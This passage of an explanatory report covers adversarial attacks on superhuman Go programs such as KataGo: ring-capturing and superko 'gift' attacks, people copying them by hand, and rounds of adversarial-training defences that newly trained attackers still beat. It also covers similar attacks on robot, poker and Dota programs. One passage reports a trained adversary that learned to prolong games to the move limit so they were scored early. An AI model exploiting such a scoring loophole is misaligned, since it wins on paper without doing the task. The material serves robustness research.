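These win rates are low, but a player of the adversary's ordinary strength should practically never win. Tony Wang made this point in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He imagined a player who wins 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3828. By the standard Elo formula, this player would be behind by

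$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035}\approx 576$$

points, for a rating of about 3250. Wang's own figure was about 3245, which he placed within the world's top 250. The confidence interval for ELF would give anything from about 3050 to 3400, but even the lowest of these is far above amateur level. Since ELF is probably stronger than any person, the implied rating should be higher still.

The adversary's results against people suggest a completely different rating. It ranked about 17 kyu on the KGS server, and Wang, a novice, beat it. GNU Go, an old program, ranks higher on the same server, between 10 and 11 kyu. In a rough chain of ratings that Wang and colleagues assembled for another purpose, Lee Sedol is 2,068 points above GNU Go, so by the Elo formula GNU Go would beat him about once in 150,000 games. The adversary ranks below GNU Go but won about one game in 28 against ELF.

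Wang added that the adversary won these games by capturing rings, so the two programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary's lower win rates against them do not mean that they are much more robust. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on individual positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently. Different programs may happen to prefer moves that make rings easier or harder to form, but he thinks the more important reason for the low win rates is that the adversary was not trained against these two programs.

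Wang pointed to a video in which two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudge ring positions in the same way as KataGo. He acknowledged that this alone did not prove that anyone could beat them from an empty board. Wang and colleagues later reported that people had reproduced the attack in games against FineArt, as they had against ELF, Leela Zero and another program, Sai.

### People who copied the attack

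Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. *Game analysis* gives his rank as 6 dan, a strong amateur level. FAR AI lists his results.

| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot and the strongest bot then available on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | Won |
| KataGo with 100,000 visits | Won the game shown |
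| Leela Zero with 100,000 visits | Won the game shown |
| Leela Zero with 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a win rate of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to nearly 100%. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He had no connection with the bot's operators, so the researchers could not have chosen a setting to make it vulnerable.

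In the most striking game, the bot started with nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with this advantage would win practically every game against any person or program. The extra stones made the attack only slightly harder to set up, because they surrounded the inner group from the start. Pelrine's outer enclosure had several gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its stones, but he captured the ring and the bot resigned.

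In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he followed the adversary's plan. By move 36 he had built the inner group. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in that area.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how other players can carry out the plan. The attacker builds a small group inside the opponent's area, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn, and starts to fill their liberties. The attacker may appear to be losing the race on an accurate count, but the program often plays elsewhere instead of defending itself. The attacker also needs to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

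Carrying out this plan takes considerable skill, and according to the blog post, most readers probably cannot do it. The novice who beat the adversary did not need that skill, because the adversary plays poorly outside its specialty and a person who notices that their ring is in danger can save it. Beating the adversary and carrying out this plan against KataGo are separate abilities, so Pelrine's wins are not evidence that any amateur can beat KataGo.

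Pelrine's results are better evidence of a shared weakness in these programs than of human players catching up with them in ordinary Go. News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* described Pelrine's result as the first human win against AI since Lee Sedol's in 2016.

### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026 a much stronger player, Ke Jie, made a similar claim in a livestream. Ke, who has won eight world titles and lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to be incompetent. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes and paraphrases him. He said that researchers first used very weak programs against strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. By his account, the person plays chaotically, the program follows along and gradually loses, and the method can work even when the program receives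 nine handicap stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this at the time.

Part of this matches the earlier evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a program that is weak by ordinary standards to beat a strong one, and Pelrine won after giving a nine-stone handicap. Tony Wang also mentioned a player who had posted videos of wins against KataGo with the same handicap.

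三言财经 gives no game record, opponent or settings for a win by Ke himself. Chaotic play is also a poor description of Pelrine's method, which requires building a ring and preventing its escape. Nobody has tested the attack on the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke. That version is similar to the vulnerable programs, so the claim is plausible, but Ke could not be certain of winning.

Shin Jin-seo gave nearly the opposite advice a month earlier, before his match against KataGo. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he said that in the AlphaGo era players could lure programs into mistakes, but now they have to beat them with skill. He and Ke may have meant different kinds of mistake or different versions of the programs. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, so a method that worked on an older network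 may need changes to beat a current one.

### Whether to call such programs superhuman

Pelrine's wins led to a dispute over whether these programs should still be called superhuman. Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman if its estimated rating is higher than the best human player's. By this definition, KataGo is superhuman with enough search, even if a person can beat it with a special strategy.

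*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses a stricter definition, under which a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. It argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that where they got this knowledge doesn't affect the result. If a chess player used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and beat him with it, people would still say the player had won.

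One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using a substantial fraction of the computation that went into training KataGo. If someone could query a perfect copy of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it, the commenter doubted that person would deserve credit for the win. The blog post's author replied that Pelrine had learned a general idea and applied it to new positions, much as a player learns from a human coach, and had not received moves from a computer during the game.

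The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally poor player could exploit. This is a guess, because nobody has trained an adversary against a perfect copy of a human player. If it is right, KataGo's worst case is much further below its average than a top human player's, and its rating is misleading when people compare the two.

The two sides agree about the results but disagree about which measure the word should describe. A rating averages a program's results over the opponents it has played, while the stricter definition concerns the best result any person can achieve against it. That best result is hard to establish because it depends on what people know. KataGo would have seemed to pass the stricter test in October 2022 but failed it a few months later, although the network Wang and colleagues attacked was still the same. If undiscovered strategies also count, it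 may never be possible to confirm that a program passes.

The rating-based definition is easier to apply. Another commenter combined the two views by calling KataGo strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows the weakness and can exploit it.

### Why years of public play had not exposed the weakness

People found other weaknesses in Go programs through ordinary use. Programs misread ladders, overlooked captures of very large groups, and made mistakes in a complicated opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Wu added special inputs to KataGo's network for ladders and large captures, and many extra training positions for the Flying Dagger. Ladders and known openings come up often enough in normal games for players to notice a program's mistakes.

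Large rings are much rarer. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and estimates that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, someone who plays 1,000 games against KataGo will see fewer than one on average. A player who does see one would still have to attack it, win, and recognise the ring shape as the reason.

Good players also have little reason to try the attack. It usually means letting the program take most of the board and then starting a race that may already be lost by an accurate count. The attack works only because the program fails to defend itself, so a player who assumes that KataGo counts liberties correctly will reject it. That assumption seems more reasonable the stronger KataGo's reputation is.

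Self-play was no more likely to reveal the mistake, because both sides use the same network and probably misjudge a ring in the same way.

The adversary's training rewarded any strategy that beat KataGo, even if it would seem unreasonable to a good player. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until they had trained the adversary. After they published its games, Wu and many others in the computer Go community confirmed the weakness, and people began to beat other programs in the same way.

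## Testing defences with old and new attacks

Once KataGo's developers knew that it misjudges large rings, they could train it on ring positions and check whether the cyclic adversary still won. Like an ordinary rating, this check does not measure the worst case. The adversary was dangerous because Wang and colleagues had trained it to beat one particular network. After further training, the network is different, and the old adversary is just one more sampled opponent, as well as the one the new network has prepared for most. Measuring how much the worst case has improved requires an adaptive attack, which means training an adversary against the defended network.

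### KataGo's training on ring positions

About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from unusual positions instead of an empty board, so that the network learns about situations that otherwise rarely come up. In December 2022 the developers wrote positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy and started 0.08% of the games from them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, call this positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides, and the value network learns from the result of each game whether the ring of stones was safe. The developers later added other kinds of ring position that Go players had found, and the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

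By May 2023 the defence seemed to work against the original adversary, but a retrained one could still beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues first played the original adversary against the then-current KataGo network at only 32 visits, and the adversary lost all 50 games. They then resumed its training against that network. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, which is 128 times as much search, and 17.5% at 100,000 visits. The extra training took about 1,155 V100 days, less than 5% of the computation used to train the network.

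A result against one opponent gives only an upper limit on KataGo's minimum win rate, so the 50 losses could not have shown that the worst case was good. For the network that Wang and colleagues first attacked, the cyclic adversary's results gave a limit of about 0.03 at 4,096 visits. For the May 2023 network at 32 visits, the same adversary's results gave a limit of 1, which holds for any program. The retrained adversary's results lowered the limit to 0.53 at 4,096 visits.

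### New attacks on later KataGo networks

Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the original attack, tested networks with much more of this training. They again used victim-play with gray-box access, and gave the adversary 600 visits per move. To save computation, they started some adversaries from a trained cyclic adversary and others from an early checkpoint, rather than from random weights. The early checkpoint did not yet use rings and could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search. Starting from it left more room for training to find a different exploit.

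The researchers first attacked KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, which had been through a year of training that included ring positions. One adversary, called the continuous adversary, started from the version that had beaten the May 2023 network, and the researchers kept replacing its victim with newer KataGo networks as they came out. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It still won by capturing rings, but it nearly always built the same shape inside them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that, because of the defence, only a narrow version of the strategy still worked consistently.

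Another adversary, which started from the early checkpoint, found a weakness that does not involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones with one. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return, but this would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which a rule called superko forbids. The adversary sets up the position so that one of its dead groups comes back to life as a result, and KataGo loses the game. KataGo's mistake is hard to explain, because it trained under superko rules, its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid, and giving up the stones would gain it nothing even without the rule.

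The gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. With much more search, KataGo avoids the mistake. After the researchers reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions. The weakness had therefore probably existed for some time, and no number of tests with ring positions would have revealed it.

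Part-way through its training, the gift adversary also found a loophole in the researchers' set-up. The training program stopped games at about 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, and the adversary learned to prolong games to this limit with ko fights. The researchers feared that it was winning games it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty eliminated them.

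In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. They call it the big adversary because it induces KataGo to form larger, more elongated rings. The big adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It started from the same earlier adversary as the continuous one but took a further 293 V100 days to train, rather than 1,098. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training because games against a victim with more search were taking too much compute.

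The big adversary also beat the December network, which it had never trained against, in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary had won only 27%, although it was trained to beat that network and its immediate predecessors. The December network was therefore more vulnerable than the 27% result suggested. An adaptive attack is far more informative than an old one, but its win rate is still only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

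### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each defence leads to a new attack, a developer could try to keep adding defences until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this with iterated adversarial training. They began with the network from the original attack and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They call the successive KataGo networks v1 to v9 and the successive adversaries a1 to a9.

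During the defence half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so self-play provided about 90% of the training data for the policy network. This procedure needs no hand-written positions and exposes KataGo to far more adversarial play than the official training does.

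| Round | Defence training, V100 days | Attack training, V100 days | Most visits used by KataGo during attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each new KataGo network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained with. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play badly by ordinary standards.

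The attacks in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly whenever KataGo used 16 visits or more, but a9 later beat all nine networks, even at 4,096 visits. Stopping after round 8 could therefore have led someone to conclude wrongly that the defence was finally working, with a failed adaptive attack as evidence. Tseng and colleagues think the weak adversaries had settled on poor strategies and kept refining them. Two of the three had also trained for a relatively short time.

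The final adversary, a9, won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It won 90% against v9 with less search. Its whole training history took 26% as much computation as v9's, which includes the computation for the adversaries used to defend v9.

However, a9 had developed alongside the defence through all nine rounds, an advantage that an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries without using v1 to v8, to represent an attacker with access only to the finished program.

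One of them, the atari adversary, started from the early checkpoint. Atari means that a group has one liberty left, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state. It induces v9 to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. This connection is normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. Eventually the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. v9 could save the ring by capturing some of the adversary's stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

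The atari adversary won 81% of its games against v9 at 512 visits, after training with only 5% as much computation as v9. Its network won 13% even without looking ahead. But the adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help much.

The other adversary, the stall adversary, was trained starting from the fully trained cyclic adversary. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns. When it does this as Black, KataGo could pass in reply and win on komi, but a setting used in the tests prevents that. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced some other attack on rings.

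v9 looks more robust in these results than in the a9 results. Two outside attacks failed once v9 searched enough, whereas the original adversary had generalised well to higher numbers of visits. But a9's wins show that v9 has weaknesses at 4,096 visits that the other two adversaries did not find. A flat training curve also does not rule out later success, as the original adversary's late progress showed.

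The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of games against v9 at 4,096 visits a side, which implies a gap of about 115 Elo points.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the details changed from round to round. One built a small living group inside the ring, and another built a very large one. In the middle rounds, the adversary marked out its own territory first and let KataGo invade, so that KataGo's stones cut off a group at the edge and formed a ring around it. The next two relied on ko fights, and a9 used a compact diamond of stones. A person who knew how to beat one of these strategies could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo had to learn most of them separately, which suggests that it learned about particular kinds of ring but not the general rule.

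### A transformer in place of convolutions

If the convolutional design causes the weakness, as Wu's hypothesis about liberties suggests, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. Their network divides the board into 2-by-2 patches, and each patch can use information from all the others in every layer.

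The program trained from scratch by self-play for 563 V100 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse when given the same computing time per move. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any retraining, about as often as it beat ELF. After another 409 V100 days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also reproduced the attack by hand. The program misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

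As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network by the same procedure. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so its strategy does not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks lost to the original adversary more often as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which is slight evidence that the transformer is more robust.

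The experiment shows that removing the convolutions does not by itself fix the weakness. Wu may still be right about how convolutional networks come to misjudge rings, because a transformer could learn a different faulty method. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave a faulty way of judging groups uncorrected.

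### A mixed network and the original adversary

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. Three of its ten blocks are transformers. They compared it with an ordinary network of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players rather than by self-play.

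For the main test of robustness, Ju and colleagues took 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo and started new games from a position in each where the ring already existed. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each position, 720 games in all. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and ResTNet lost 23.9%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the difference is not due to chance.

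They also trained both networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. On the ring positions, ResTNet's mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the other network. A confident wrong prediction has an error of 4, and a neutral prediction of 0 has an error of 1. ResTNet is therefore much less often confidently wrong about rings, but its predictions are no more accurate on average than always answering 0.

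Ju and colleagues used only the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo, and report no adaptive attack. They suggest designing other adversaries as future work. A low loss rate against the original adversary is weak evidence of robustness, because a retrained adversary could do much better. ELF, which had no defence, lost only 3.5% of its games to the original adversary, and the vision transformer went from losing 2.5% to losing 78% once the adversary had trained against it. These percentages are not directly comparable with ResTNet's 23.9%, because the ELF and vision transformer games started from an empty board, where the adversary first has to create the ring.

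The convolutional network learned from human games, yet it lost 70% of the games that began with a ring, which suggests that self-play alone doesn't cause the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may matter more than who played the games. Some of the losses may just reflect weak play in difficult positions, because this network is much weaker than a fully trained KataGo.

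### KataGo's 2026 transformer networks

KataGo itself began to use transformers in the summer of 2026, according to the news log of its public training run, in which volunteers generate games on their own computers. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official release to support transformer networks, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Version 1.18 then made transformers faster and corrected some rules used in generating games. On 25 August, the developers uploaded the first transformer networks to the main run and prepared to use them for self-play. On 15 September, they reported that training was going well, but that problems in it had probably left the networks weaker than they should be.

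AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a commercial game-analysis service, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of playouts, and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It gives no measurements. A program could also misread ordinary fights less often and still have a serious weakness in handling rings.

All the strength figures on the training site come from sampled opponents. KataGo's ratings are based on more than two million games among its own networks, and the developers warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. The developers use a variety of networks, which helps avoid rock-paper-scissors cycles among them, but none of these was trained specifically to beat the new networks.

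The log contains no test of the transformer networks against any old or new adversary, so we can't tell from it whether anyone has trained an adversary against them. The change of design is not evidence that they are safe. The closest precedent, the earlier vision transformer, was vulnerable, but it was a small experimental network that had never trained on ring positions. KataGo's main run had included such positions since 2022, so the new networks may well resist the known attacks. But the May 2024 network showed that resisting known attacks does not guarantee resistance to new ones.

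### How far the defences raise the attacker's cost

The table compares the results of earlier attacks with those of adaptive attacks. The last column gives the computation used to train each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversaries it was built from, as a percentage of the computation used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's figure is 10% here rather than 14%.

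| Defended network | Earlier attack's win rate | Adaptive attack's win rate | Adaptive attack's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% |
| v9, after nine rounds | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |
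| ResTNet | 23.9% from ring positions | None reported | – |
| KataGo transformers, 2026 | None reported | None reported | – |

In the first four rows, the adaptive attack won far more often than the earlier attacks, even though the victim searched at least as much. A developer who relied on the earlier attacks would have approved all four networks.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their three defences withstands a newly trained adversary, but they also say that the defences increase the computation needed to find an attack.

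The best evidence that the defence makes attacks take more training compute comes from v9. After 1,206 V100 days of training, the original adversary won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits against a KataGo network that had only the rule against passing. After 1,401 V100 days, the atari adversary won 4% against v9, also at 4,096 visits. With less search, the defence made no such difference. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% after about 500 V100 days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

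The defended KataGo networks also benefit more from search. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the undefended network at 10 million visits. At 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth as much search, the adaptive attacks won 27% against the December 2023 network and 56% against the May 2024 network. The big adversary won 35% against the December network, also at 65,536 visits. Some of this gap may come from the attackers' training, because the original adversary trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits, and the newer ones trained against victims using about a thousand at most.

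Tseng and colleagues also play the victim against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits, and measure how quickly it overcomes the copy as its own search increases. The strongest adversaries are harder to overcome than the copy, even though they are much worse at Go. Extra search therefore helps less against the learned exploits than against an ordinary strong opponent. The gift and atari attacks are exceptions, and enough search largely stops them.

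The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker can reuse. The big adversary had already been trained for 3,378 V100 days and needed only 293 more to beat the May 2024 network. Ju and colleagues' experiment shows that outside researchers can obtain the original adversary, so publishing an attack gives later attackers a starting point as well as helping developers defend their program.

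Blocking a known attack takes less computation than discovering it. Over the nine rounds, defence used 282 V100 days and attack used about 5,100, or 18 times as much. KataGo's official defence probably took little computation as well. KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 used about 18,400 V100 days, but if 0.3% of that went into games that started from ring positions, those games used only about 55. Retraining the original adversary until it became the big adversary took about 1,450 V100 days. Tseng and colleagues put this at 8% of the computation used for the defence, a figure that appears to count all 18,400 days as defence. That understates how much computation the attack needed relative to the defence, since most of KataGo's training served to make it stronger in general.

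The defender's apparent advantage in these figures depends on knowing about an attack before training against it. In iterated adversarial training, the defender supplies the computation for both sides and spends about 95% of it on finding attacks, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Tseng and colleagues argue that this favours attackers, though they also suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a program fully. Nine rounds did not come close to covering all the attacks on rings, and the gift attack exploits a different weakness.

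All the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested clearly fail another of their standards. They call a program human-robust if it never loses through mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid. We can apply the test by imagining an observer who knows when the program is about to go wrong and lets a person choose the move at that point. An amateur would capture the small group inside the ring against the cyclic attacks, keep the two stones against the gift attack, and avoid filling their own last liberty against the atari adversary. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against these attacks practically every time. Making attacks require more resources does not satisfy this standard, because it doesn't depend on the resources an attacker has.

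Making exploits take more computation to find would protect a program from a casual opponent who has to discover one alone. It offers less protection once someone has published an exploit in a form that people can learn. Pelrine reproduced the big adversary's strategy by hand against the December 2023 network, so the computation to find it was needed only once.

Tseng and colleagues propose improving the defences with more efficient methods of finding attacks, which would let developers train against many more of them, and with better learning methods, which might allow a program to generalise from a few rings to all rings. They also mention training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games have done, and updating a program while someone is attacking it. This last change would remove the assumption, common to all the attacks described so far, that the victim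 stays fixed while the adversary learns.

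## Whether other games show the same gap

KataGo's losses might come from something peculiar to Go, such as large groups whose safety is hard to judge. If so, programs for other games should do about as well against adversarial opponents as against sampled ones. Researchers had looked for adversarial opponents in other games years before anyone attacked KataGo. Some trained an adversary against a frozen victim, which is a strong test, while others only invited the public to try to win.

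### Simulated robots

The attack on KataGo had a direct forerunner in robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked neural networks that control simulated robots in one-on-one contests, including sumo wrestling and a football penalty shootout. Other researchers had trained these networks by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of themselves, for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

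The clearest result comes from a contest in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of its games. The adversary won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner and repeated the games.

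| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker helps the runner against an ordinary opponent but makes it lose to the adversary. A runner that ignored the adversary would win almost every game, so the adversary is useless as a blocker in the normal sense. This is similar to Go, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

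The attack worked less well in the other contests. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls first, so the adversary couldn't simply lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence what the victim observes (15 values instead of 24). But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

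Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping it. Much the same happened later when KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions.

### No-limit poker

Poker researchers found an even larger gap with a much simpler attacker. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and may bet any number of their chips. Winnings are measured in big blinds, where one big blind is the size of a compulsory opening bet. In the 2016 edition of an annual competition for programs that play this game, the top three were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

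In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested two of those three programs and two older ones with an exploiter they call local best response, which needs no training.

1. Before the betting, treat every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, ask the program how probable that action would have been with each pair, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
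3. For each permitted bet, calculate the expected gain on the assumption that nobody raises again and that the opponent can fold only at once.
4. Make the most profitable move, or fold if no move has a positive expected gain.

The expected gain from a bet of *a* chips is

$$U(a)=f\cdot\text{pot}+(1-f)\,\bigl[w(\text{pot}+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\bigr],$$

where *f* is the probability that the opponent folds, *w* is the probability of winning if they don't, and *c* is the number of chips needed to match the previous bet. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to match, and the exploiter bets 10 with a hand that wins only 30% of the time when called. If the opponent folds half the time, the bet gains 4.5 chips on average. The exploiter can calculate *f* because it can query the program's strategy, much as an attacker with gray-box access can query KataGo's network.

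The exploiter plays legal poker throughout, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. The table gives its winnings in big blinds per hand when it can choose among 56 bet sizes.

| Program | Exploiter may bet in every round | Exploiter bets only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
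| Act1 2016 | 2.43 | 3.30 |

Every program therefore loses more than four times as much to this exploiter as it would by folding every hand. The tournament results did not show this weakness. Slumbot had also beaten Act1 in direct play but loses more to the exploiter, so the two tests rank the programs differently.

A tester who used only the exploiter in the first column, which bets in every round, would have missed most of the problem. That exploiter tends to bet too much too early, before it has learned much about the opponent's cards. The tester would have concluded that three of the four programs lose about as much in the worst case as a player who always folds.

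Most of the weakness comes from how the programs simplify the game. No-limit hold'em has over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so developers computed an approximate equilibrium for a smaller game in which similar hands count as the same hand and only a few bet sizes exist. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but uses only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of the player's chips. When the exploiter used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a true best response with the same sizes would have won 0.09. With 56 sizes, the exploiter won 2.40, so a tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the program was robust.

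These figures describe programs from 2013 to 2016. Lisý and Bowling expected programs to come close to equilibrium in the full game only with a substantial change of method. New methods soon followed. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Reasoning* that DeepStack (2017) combined learning with search, and that it and later programs matched elite human players. The losses of Slumbot and Act1 should not be attributed to these newer programs.

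### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI let people look for exploits in its programs for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. The first program played one against one. In August 2017 it beat several top professionals, including Arteezy by 10-0, and one of them called it unbeatable. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament, who could try to beat it by any means, found three kinds of exploit in over 1,000 games. One was to lure the game's minor computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map. The program could not handle this and eventually lost one of its towers. Another was to buy two particular items that made the player faster than the program at the start, and the third took a lot of skill.

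The next program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five. In August 2018 it won a match against strong players but lost the third game. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience had picked the program's characters for that game to make it lose. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2-0.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that winning a match does not prove that a program can handle everything people might try. OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, partly to see whether creative play could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often as soon as they were losing. It won 99.0% of the other 4,117 games.

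Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes these as consecutive wins with one consistent strategy. The team avoided group fights, in which OpenAI Five was strong, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. It also used invisibility, which the program had not learned to deal with, to escape and strike again.

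A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in about 1,000 attempts, so this team had probably found a way to win most of its games. Its precise win rate can't be calculated because the number of games it lost while working out the strategy is unknown. The ten wins barely changed OpenAI Five's overall win rate, which would have been 99.6% without them instead of 99.4%.

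GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written game programs. The ten wins don't contradict this, because the strategy needed a coordinated team of good players. But other teams had only four days to learn it. The public also had to find weaknesses by hand, and nobody had attacked KataGo successfully that way in three years of public play.

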